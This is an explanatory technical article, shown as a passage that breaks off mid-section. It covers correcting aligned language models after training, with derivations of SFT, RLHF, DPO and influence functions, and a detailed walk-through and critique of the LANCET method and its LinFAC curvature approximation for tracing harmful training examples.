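# Correcting an aligned language model after training: removing harmful behaviour while keeping general utility

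## What it means to correct an aligned model after training

A correction is further training of a finished language model, meant to remove one unwanted behaviour and change nothing else. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. Alignment training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The model can also learn from alignment examples that are harmful, mistaken or out of date.

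*Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes LANCET, a method that traces a model's bad outputs back to the training examples that contributed to them and trains the model away from those examples without new human labels. Like any correction, it starts from the model as it was before, called the original model. It should preserve that model's utility, which is everything the model should still do well, such as reasoning or giving helpful answers.

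### How alignment training shapes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts, written by people or a stronger model, by raising the probability of those responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole response under a model with parameters $\theta$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A model without this training might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers "Paris". Plain SFT has no negative examples, so training raises the probability of a harmful response in the dataset in the same way as a good one.

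Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own responses score highly, with a penalty for straying from its starting point:

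$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through more stages, but Lambert still treats preference training as a core one.

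The penalty term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the original model gives each of two answers half the time and the corrected model gives one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37 with the corrected model as $p$ and 0.51 with the original as $p$. Averaging over the corrected model's responses detects new responses that the original would rarely produce, while averaging over the original's responses detects those that the corrected model has dropped. The quantity inside the brackets, with the corrected model in the numerator and the original in the denominator, is the log-ratio of a response.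 Most correction methods lower it on some examples and keep it near zero on others.

KL divergence also indicates how much training has damaged a model's older skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of these skills correlated closely with the divergence between the trained model and its starting point ($R^2 = 0.96$), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task.

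Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the RLHF objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

The best model, in other words, is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

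$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so two responses to the same prompt carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response $y$ to the prompt, with the trained model on top and the reference model below. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, this leaves the DPO loss:

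$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

If the two responses answered different prompts $x$ and $x'$, a term $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$ would remain, and the derivation would fail. This matters for correction because LANCET, which borrows from DPO, pairs responses to different prompts.

Each DPO step is meant to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues dropped the weighting, the model could degenerate. Lambert notes that even with the weighting, the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability may go to responses that the training data never covered. Any method that works by making certain outputs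 less likely may carry the same risk.

### The problem and the usual remedies

Zhang and colleagues consider a developer who has trained a model on all of a dataset $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_N\}$ of prompts with responses, $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, where some examples are inappropriate. Someone then observes a handful of bad outputs, called influence queries. The task is to change the model's parameters so that the behaviour behind those outputs disappears, with no budget for human labelling. The correction trains against a forget set of examples that show the behaviour. It also uses a retain set of examples on which the corrected model should behave as the original did.

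Bad examples can get into $D$ because norms change. Zhang and colleagues mention the film *Gone with the Wind*, once celebrated and later criticised for its portrayal of race. Labels can also be unreliable from the start. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding the annotators who answered most inconsistently flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that many of the original verdicts rest on unstable judgements, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong.

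The obvious remedy is to collect new preference data and continue the alignment training. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that a smallish contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, with the early batches partly used for calibration. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models, reports lower costs of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

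Relabelling the old data has the same bottleneck, because someone must read it. On the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week. At that rate, relabelling 100,000 old pairs would take 33 to 50 weeks. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately challenging queries, annotators took an average of 419 seconds to make a simple choice between two long responses.

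The argument from cost has weakened, though, because an AI model can now label the data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that on a helpfulness task a human-labelled pair costs about 1.30 dollars and a synthetic one about one cent. Their models reached high win rates with 200 to 400 dollars of synthetic data. Human data matched synthetic data on helpfulness only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of the three models; on summarisation it never did. These experiments covered helpfulness and summarisation, so they don't show that cheap labels can remove a harmful behaviour. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias, and a judge model that learned last decade's norms could apply them again when relabelling the data. Apart from cost, Zhang and colleagues note that it is uncertain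 whether new data really overrides what the model learned from the old data.

Retraining without the bad examples would settle that doubt, but someone must first find those examples, and the retraining can take a lot of computing. Lambert gives figures for Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its SFT stage alone took four parallel runs, each using 256 graphics processors for 36 hours, or about 37,000 processor-hours in total. A later extension of the reinforcement learning used 224 processors for 21 days, or roughly another 113,000 processor-hours.

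### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers mostly call this kind of removal "machine unlearning". In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that the name covers two different problems. Let $A(D)$ be the model produced by running the training procedure $A$ on the dataset $D$, and let $S$ be the forget set.

- **Untraining** undoes the effect of having trained on the particular examples in $S$. It succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained from scratch on everything except $S$.
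- **Unlearning** removes the whole behaviour that $S$ represents. Let $S^{\mathrm{full}}$ be all the examples in $D$ that show the behaviour, of which $S$ is a representative part. Unlearning succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S^{\mathrm{full}})$, a model that never saw any of them.

Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so the same procedure yields a slightly different model each time. "Indistinguishable" therefore describes the distributions of models that the two procedures produce. Untraining uses a definition of this closeness from earlier work. For any set of possible models, the probability that one procedure produces a model in the set can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other's probability, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a close match.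 Triantafillou and colleagues leave the measure of closeness open for unlearning and call their definition a sketch.

Their example is a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars. The forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets those two circles right, since it can learn about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star. Similarly, suppose a chatbot's alignment data contains 1,000 insulting replies and a search finds 50 of them. Perfect untraining gives the model that would have resulted from training without those 50, which would very likely still insult people because it learned from the other 950. Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

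The gap also appears in experiments. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. A correction that starts from a few observed outputs will usually have a similarly incomplete forget set.

The two goals therefore need different tests. A membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given example was in its training data, is a reasonable check on untraining. It is a weak check on unlearning, because a model can pass it for every example in the forget set and still misbehave. The two goals also need different retain sets. For untraining, the retain set is everything outside $S$, which in the chatbot example includes the 950 insults that nobody found. A correction that aims to remove the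 behaviour should not preserve those insults.

Researchers have not settled on the vocabulary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to use other names, such as alignment or suppression, for the removal of harmful behaviour. They argue that "harmful behaviour" is defined by a policy rather than a list of examples. For instance, someone has to decide whether a model that must not help with bombs should refuse only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. A lower overlap with the forbidden answers also doesn't always mean that a model is closer to a retrained one. A model that refuses everything can reduce that overlap to zero, whereas a retrained model would still get some of the answers partly right.

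The unlearning standard fits correction better, because the developer cares about the behaviour and not about 50 particular examples. But Triantafillou and colleagues accept that it applies only where a well-defined part of the training data carries the behaviour, and that researchers working on large pretrained models often neither control nor know the training data. A chatbot might have learned insults from the web before alignment training. If so, it would still sometimes insult users after being retrained without any of the 1,000 bad replies, so meeting this standard would not be enough for a developer who wants the insults gone.

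Matching a retrained model exactly is also computationally infeasible for large language models, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). On a small scale, researchers can get round this by training a contaminated model on safe data mixed with known harmful examples. Because they know all the harmful examples, they can retrain from the same starting point without them and compare the corrected model with the result.

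To make a correction like LANCET's, the developer first finds the training examples behind the observed bad outputs. LANCET does this by computing influence scores, which estimate how much each example contributed. The developer then trains the model further to make the harmful responses less likely, using a penalty or a set of retained examples to preserve its other behaviour. Finally, the developer tests whether the harmful behaviour is gone on both the prompts used in the correction and other prompts, whether the model is still as useful, and whether the harmful behaviour returns after more training.

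## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to training examples

The direct way to learn whether a training example contributed to a bad output is to retrain the model without that example and see whether the output becomes less likely. Checking $N$ examples this way takes $N$ extra training runs. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) then made it work on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. LANCET uses the same basic formula but a cruder, much faster approximation for the part that takes the most computation.

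### The influence function

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$, where $L$ is the SFT loss. Now give one example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z_m, \theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and $\varepsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\varepsilon$

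$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes $H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second becomes $\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$, because the rest of the product rule still carries a factor of $\varepsilon$ and vanishes. Rearranging shows how the optimum moves:

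$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

What matters for correction is the effect on the influence query, with its prompt $x_q$ and bad response $y_q$. By the chain rule, the influence score is

$$I(z_m, q) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \log \pi_{\theta^*(\varepsilon)}(y_q \mid x_q) = -\nabla \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y_q \mid x_q)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

A positive score means that more weight on the example makes the bad output more likely, so removing the example should make that output less likely. A negative score means the reverse, so removing the example should make the bad output more likely.

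Single examples rarely have much effect. Grosse and colleagues use a scale on which a score of 1 means that one more copy of the example would multiply the probability of the whole response by $e$, about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had an example above 1. But in their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of examples accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This suggests that a fairly small forget set can account for a good share of the influence even when no single example does, although these figures are for pretraining text and alignment data may behave differently.

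### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the curvature matrix $H = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Moving the first parameter raises the loss over the whole training set four times as much as moving the second by the same amount, so the rest of the data constrains the first parameter more tightly. The query gradient is $(2, 1)$, so raising either parameter makes the bad output more likely, and the first has twice the effect.

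Example A has the loss gradient $(-2, 0.5)$. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the first parameter and lowers the second. Example B has the loss gradient $(1, 1)$, so training on it lowers both parameters.

Multiplying the query gradient by the inverse curvature gives $(2/4,\, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)$. The scores are then

$$I_A = -(0.5 \times (-2) + 1 \times 0.5) = 0.5 \qquad I_B = -(0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 1) = -1.5$$

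Example A promotes the bad output and B suppresses it. If we leave out the curvature and use the query gradient $(2, 1)$ directly, the scores become 3.5 and −3. The signs are the same, but A now looks stronger than B, even though its actual effect is a third of B's. Most of A's apparent strength comes from its effect on the parameter that the other data constrains.

Accounting for curvature can also change a score's sign. If A's gradient were $(-2, 1.5)$, its score would be 2.5 without curvature and −0.5 with it. LANCET makes the responses in positively scored examples less likely and those in negatively scored examples more likely, so ignoring curvature would lead it to make A's response less likely instead of more likely.

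The product of the inverse curvature and the query gradient doesn't depend on the training example, so one computation per query is enough. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

### What the score estimates in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but neither is true of a large neural network. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, which can leave $H$ without an inverse. Developers also stop training before it converges, so the gradient isn't zero and $H$ can have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions.

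Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example. They trained image classifiers, deleted a random training example, retrained from scratch, and repeated this for 20 examples. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 for a simple network and 0.09 for ResNet-20, a deeper one, so the estimates did not usefully predict the results of retraining.

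The same estimates did closely match something else, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the finished parameters $\theta^s$ respond when $\varepsilon$ changes in this objective:

$$\theta^s(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

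$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the new model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's. It equals the loss at the new prediction minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old prediction. For the losses used in language modelling, minimising it is equivalent to training on the finished model's predictions instead of the original labels. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to the finished model's. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the finished model is the optimum by construction, even if its training stopped early.

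The PBRF therefore describes the effect of slightly changing how much one example counts, while keeping everything else as close as possible to the finished model. Its correlation with the influence estimates was 0.98 for the simple network and 0.81 for ResNet-20. Rank correlations, which matter more for a method that sorts examples, were sometimes lower, at 0.52 for one of the five networks.

Only the curvature term in the formula changes:

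$$I(z_m, q) = -\nabla \log \pi_{\theta^s}(y_q \mid x_q)^\top (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding $\lambda\mathbf{I}$ (damping), where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, makes it invertible. Engineers had already been using this replacement as a practical fix. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that it gives the exact influence for the PBRF, not just an approximation to the classical influence.

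So an influence score doesn't predict what a retrained model would do, although the retrained model is the usual standard for unlearning. This may matter less for correction than for other uses, because a correction, like the change the score estimates, is a limited change to a finished model. But the score is a first-order estimate for one example, and a correction trains on many. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply as they removed more examples. Grosse and colleagues also expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training, and they did not test how well it captures training as a whole.

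### EK-FAC: replacing one huge matrix with small ones

$G$ has a row and a column for every parameter. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the size LANCET's main experiment used, $G$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Iterative methods such as LiSSA avoid writing out the matrix, but they can take thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

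Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It begins by treating the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. For a single token, let $a$ be the layer's input and $b$ the gradient of the log-probability at the layer's output. The gradient for the weights combines every entry of $a$ with every entry of $b$, and the layer's block of $G$ is the average of $aa^\top \otimes bb^\top$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. EK-FAC then treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, so that the average splits in two:

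$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top \otimes bb^\top] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[bb^\top] = \mathbf{A} \otimes \mathbf{B}$$

The inverse of $\mathbf{A} \otimes \mathbf{B}$ is $\mathbf{A}^{-1} \otimes \mathbf{B}^{-1}$, so only the two small matrices need to be inverted. If $V$ is the query gradient for the layer, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, applying the inverse to it gives $\mathbf{B}^{-1} V \mathbf{A}^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block would have about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while the two factors together have 285 million.

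The independence assumption loses information, such as whether large inputs and large gradients tend to occur together. The eigenvalue correction recovers some of this information. For each direction (eigenvector) that the two factors give, it replaces the curvature with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. It doesn't change the directions themselves, which may still be wrong.

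Findings differ on how much this last step helps. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from the uncorrected eigenvalues. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear benefit from the correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC, the same method without it. They also used a different measure. They trained models with and without the sentences that showed a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and checked whether the top-ranked examples had that property.

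There is more agreement that some curvature is better than none. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods and found that the one without curvature was consistently the weakest and K-FAC the most reliable overall. Grosse and colleagues found that, on an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF about equally well, and both matched it better than the plain dot product of gradients did. The examples that the plain dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

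Researchers still regularly use EK-FAC to trace fine-tuning data, for example in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Newer methods such as TrackStar and LoGra compress the gradients to save memory, and others compare activations instead of gradients.

### LinFAC: treating a whole block as one layer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A basic feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first expands a vector from width $D$ to width $kD$, and the second brings it back to $D$. ($D$ here is a width, not the dataset.) EK-FAC fits a pair of factors to each matrix. LinFAC, which Zhang and colleagues devised for LANCET, instead treats the whole block as a single imaginary linear layer with $D$ inputs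 and $D$ outputs. It uses only the vectors entering the block and the gradients at its output, so it never computes the imaginary layer's weights.

LinFAC also adds up the inputs and gradients over a sequence before building the factors. For $R$ sampled sequences of $T$ tokens each,

$$\hat{\mathbf{A}} = \frac{1}{RT^2}\sum_{n=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_t a_t^n\Big)\Big(\sum_t a_t^n\Big)^{\!\top} \qquad \hat{\mathbf{B}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{n=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_t b_t^n\Big)\Big(\sum_t b_t^n\Big)^{\!\top}$$

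Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to account for dependence between tokens. Their claim that EK-FAC ignores this dependence is only partly right. Grosse and colleagues fit $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ as if tokens were independent, but they fit the corrected eigenvalues to gradients summed over the whole sequence.

LinFAC's sums have a weakness of their own, because they discard which input went with which gradient. Suppose a sequence has two tokens, with $a = b = 1$ for the first and $a = b = -1$ for the second. The true gradient is $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$, but the separate sums are both zero, so this sequence adds nothing to either factor. (The gradients of the query and the training examples don't have this problem, since LinFAC pairs $a$ and $b$ token by token before summing.)

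Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, had already studied these factors under the name K-FAC-reduce. They proved that the approximation is exact for purely linear networks whose loss has one term per input, as in image classification. They derived a different version, K-FAC-expand, for losses with a term for every token, as in language models. The two versions gave similar results when used to speed up the training of image and graph networks, but they did not test influence scores. K-FAC-reduce took 70% as long as K-FAC-expand on a small language model.

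The surrogate layer makes the larger saving. For each weight matrix with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, Zhang and colleagues count $M^3 + P^3$ operations to invert the factors and $M^2P + MP^2$ to apply them to a query gradient. With the usual expansion factor of $k = 4$, the totals for a feed-forward block are about $170D^3$ for EK-FAC and $4D^3$ for LinFAC. Splitting the count into its parts gives:

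| | Inverting the factors | Applying them to a query | Total | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, two layers | $130D^3$ | $40D^3$ | $170D^3$ | $42D^2$ |
| LinFAC, one surrogate layer | $2D^3$ | $2D^3$ | $4D^3$ | $3D^2$ |

The total suggests a more than fortyfold reduction in computation. But Grosse and colleagues point out that the inversion is done once and reused for every query. With many queries, the reduction falls towards twentyfold, which is still large. These counts also leave out constant factors and the computation needed for gradients.

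LinFAC also loses some accuracy, which the count doesn't measure. A feed-forward block with $k = 4$ has $8D^2$ weights, and LinFAC replaces them with $D^2$ imaginary ones. Two examples that activate quite different units in the middle of the block can therefore look alike if their inputs and output gradients are similar. Zhang and colleagues justify the replacement by citing work on linear approximations to neural networks, but a feed-forward block is not linear. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) is more cautious in attention blocks. It joins two related weight matrices and fits EK-FAC to the pair, which keeps the real weights in the calculation.

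### LANCET's search, step by step

The search starts by estimating the curvature. Zhang and colleagues sample prompts from the training set, let the model write the responses, and compute $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{B}}$ from the results. Using the model's own outputs is standard because gradients computed from the training labels would give a different, less suitable matrix. Grosse and colleagues feed in the real training text and have the model sample only the next token at each position.

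The sample also needs at least $D$ sequences. Each sequence adds a single vector to each factor, so a smaller sample would leave the factors with no inverse, and LinFAC's formula as written has no damping to prevent this.

**Batching the queries.** The next step is to group similar influence queries and average their gradients, so that each group needs only one multiplication by the inverse curvature. Zhang and colleagues use K-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters around central points, and suggest ten clusters. Their main experiment had 92 queries, so ten clusters would cut these multiplications from 92 to 10.

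Batching also deals with a problem in the scores. When Zhang and colleagues used one query at a time, some plainly harmful examples received negative scores, as if they protected against harm. Their explanation is that the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making one harmful answer more likely can make another less likely.

Suppose a user asks how to make money illegally, and the model suggests robbing a bank 30% of the time, suggests selling drugs 30% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. More training on an example about selling drugs raises the share of drug answers to 50%, and the other two shrink in proportion, so bank robbery falls to about 21%. If bank robbery is the only query, the drug example appears to reduce harmful behaviour, and LANCET would then train the model towards it.

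Averaging over both harmful answers gives the example the positive score it should have, because the log-probability of the drug answer rises by 0.51 and that of the robbery answer falls by 0.34, an average rise of about 0.09. An example that raises refusals from 40% to 60% lowers the log-probability of each harmful answer by 0.41, so its score stays negative.

This competition is between answers to the same prompt, while a cluster contains different prompts. The explanation therefore assumes that the model responds similarly to similar prompts. This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately. They do report that no harmful examples had negative scores once they clustered the queries.

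The effect on the corrected model was mixed. The table gives harmfulness and helpfulness scores from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the spread over repeated runs:

| | Harmfulness, influence queries | Harmfulness, unseen prompts | Helpfulness, influence queries | Helpfulness, unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries | 0.581 ± 0.034 | 0.657 ± 0.033 | 0.475 ± 0.046 | 0.502 ± 0.040 |
| Batched queries | 0.616 ± 0.029 | 0.587 ± 0.035 | 0.479 ± 0.037 | 0.510 ± 0.038 |

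Batching made the model less harmful on unseen prompts. It also made the model somewhat more harmful on the influence queries themselves, though that difference is about the size of the spread. This may be because averaging keeps what the queries have in common and loses what is specific to each. That is probably a good trade, since the aim is to remove the whole behaviour.

*Concept Influence* (2026) also averages query gradients, but over the responses that show an unwanted trait most strongly. Grosse and colleagues keep the queries separate and compress each gradient, so that a single pass over the training data can serve many queries.

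**Shortlisting.** Computing a gradient for every training example is expensive, so LANCET first narrows the field with TF-IDF, a search technique that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Zhang and colleagues follow Grosse and colleagues, whose version weights a word $t$ by

$$\log\left(\frac{C - c(t) + 0.5}{c(t) + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of texts and $c(t)$ the number that contain the word. In a set of 40,000 texts, a word found in 40 of them gets a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in half of them gets 0.7.

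LANCET keeps only 100 examples in each shortlist. The training set in the main experiment had 41,709 examples, of which 1,890 were unsafe, so one shortlist could include at most about 5% of the unsafe ones. Ten shortlists, one per cluster, could include at most about half.

The shortlist is also biased towards examples that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues kept 10,000 examples per query and still warned that the filter hides cases where the model generalises between texts with few words in common. This problem may get worse as models grow. In their 810-million-parameter model, the top examples for a query about being shut down mostly shared short phrases with the query, while in the 52-billion-parameter model they shared its theme.

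How much a shortlist misses depends on the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested BM25, a close relative of TF-IDF, as a search method on its own. It found the training sentences behind reflexive pronouns perfectly, because they contain words like "himself", whereas the influence methods got at most 30% of their top ten right. BM25 did worse than the best influence method for facts and for two of the other three grammatical patterns. An insult or a slur might be as easy to find by its words as a reflexive pronoun, but a habit of giving overconfident medical advice probably wouldn't be.

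Searching by meaning also misses influential examples. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a text classifier trained on about 390,000 examples, shortlisting those whose internal representations in the model were closest to the query's. A shortlist of 50,000 kept close to 60% of the most influential examples, and one of 5,000 kept about 20%. Both results are far better than chance, but LANCET's shortlist is a much smaller fraction of its dataset, so it may miss more.

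LANCET scores each example on the shortlist by computing the gradient of the loss at each surrogate layer and taking its dot product with the prepared query vector. The sign of the score separates examples that may share almost all their vocabulary. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the query was a user's request for help getting away with a crime, paired with a refusal. The highest-scoring example was another refusal, to a user asking how to get away with a hate crime. In the lowest-scoring example, the assistant explained how to frame someone. Because the query contained a good response, a positive score marked an example that supported good behaviour. When the query contains a harmful response, a positive score marks an example that supports harmful behaviour.

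### How LinFAC compares with EK-FAC

Zhang and colleagues mixed known unsafe examples into safe data from three public safety datasets, Safe RLHF, BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH, and compared how well LinFAC and EK-FAC retrieved them. They plotted precision (the share of retrieved examples that were unsafe) against recall (the share of all the unsafe examples that were retrieved). LinFAC's curve was above EK-FAC's or close to it on all three datasets. They give no summary statistic for the gap, so it is safest to conclude only that LinFAC loses little or nothing at this task despite its cruder approximation. Retrieved examples with lower influence scores were also less harmful, as judged by a cost model (a model trained to score how harmful a response is).

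But this test measures how well the scores pick out unsafe examples, not whether those examples caused the bad outputs. An unsafe example on the right topic counts as a success even if it had no effect on the model. Finding out whether the examples caused the outputs requires other tests, such as comparing the effect of training on the traced examples with that of training on a random selection.

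LinFAC was also much faster in practice. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the inverse-curvature step, which is consistent with the operation counts. The advantage probably depends on having a short list of examples, because both methods still need a forward and a backward pass through the model for every example they score. These passes take little time for 100 examples, but in a search of the whole training set they could take more time than LinFAC saves.

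## Whether the traced examples are the ones that matter

LinFAC's retrieval test could not show whether the examples it found had caused the bad outputs. To test for cause, researchers remove or change the traced examples, retrain the model from the same starting point, and measure how much the behaviour changes. They repeat this with an equal number of random examples, because shrinking the dataset may weaken a behaviour a little whichever examples are removed.

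Deleting traced examples has reduced some narrow harmful behaviours but barely changed general habits of style and tone. Changing what the model learns from the traced examples has usually had more effect than deleting them.

### Early failures

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first tested an easier question, whether influence functions can find harmful examples that the experimenters planted. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with ordinary instructions. When the two kinds were equally common, the top-scoring example for a harmful output was harmful at least 82% of the time. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 21%, depending on the model and the version of the method, compared with 8% for picking at random.

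A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the query and each training example, still ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time. It was much worse at finding all the harmful examples, with about half of them in its top 20 for Llama and 16% for Mistral.

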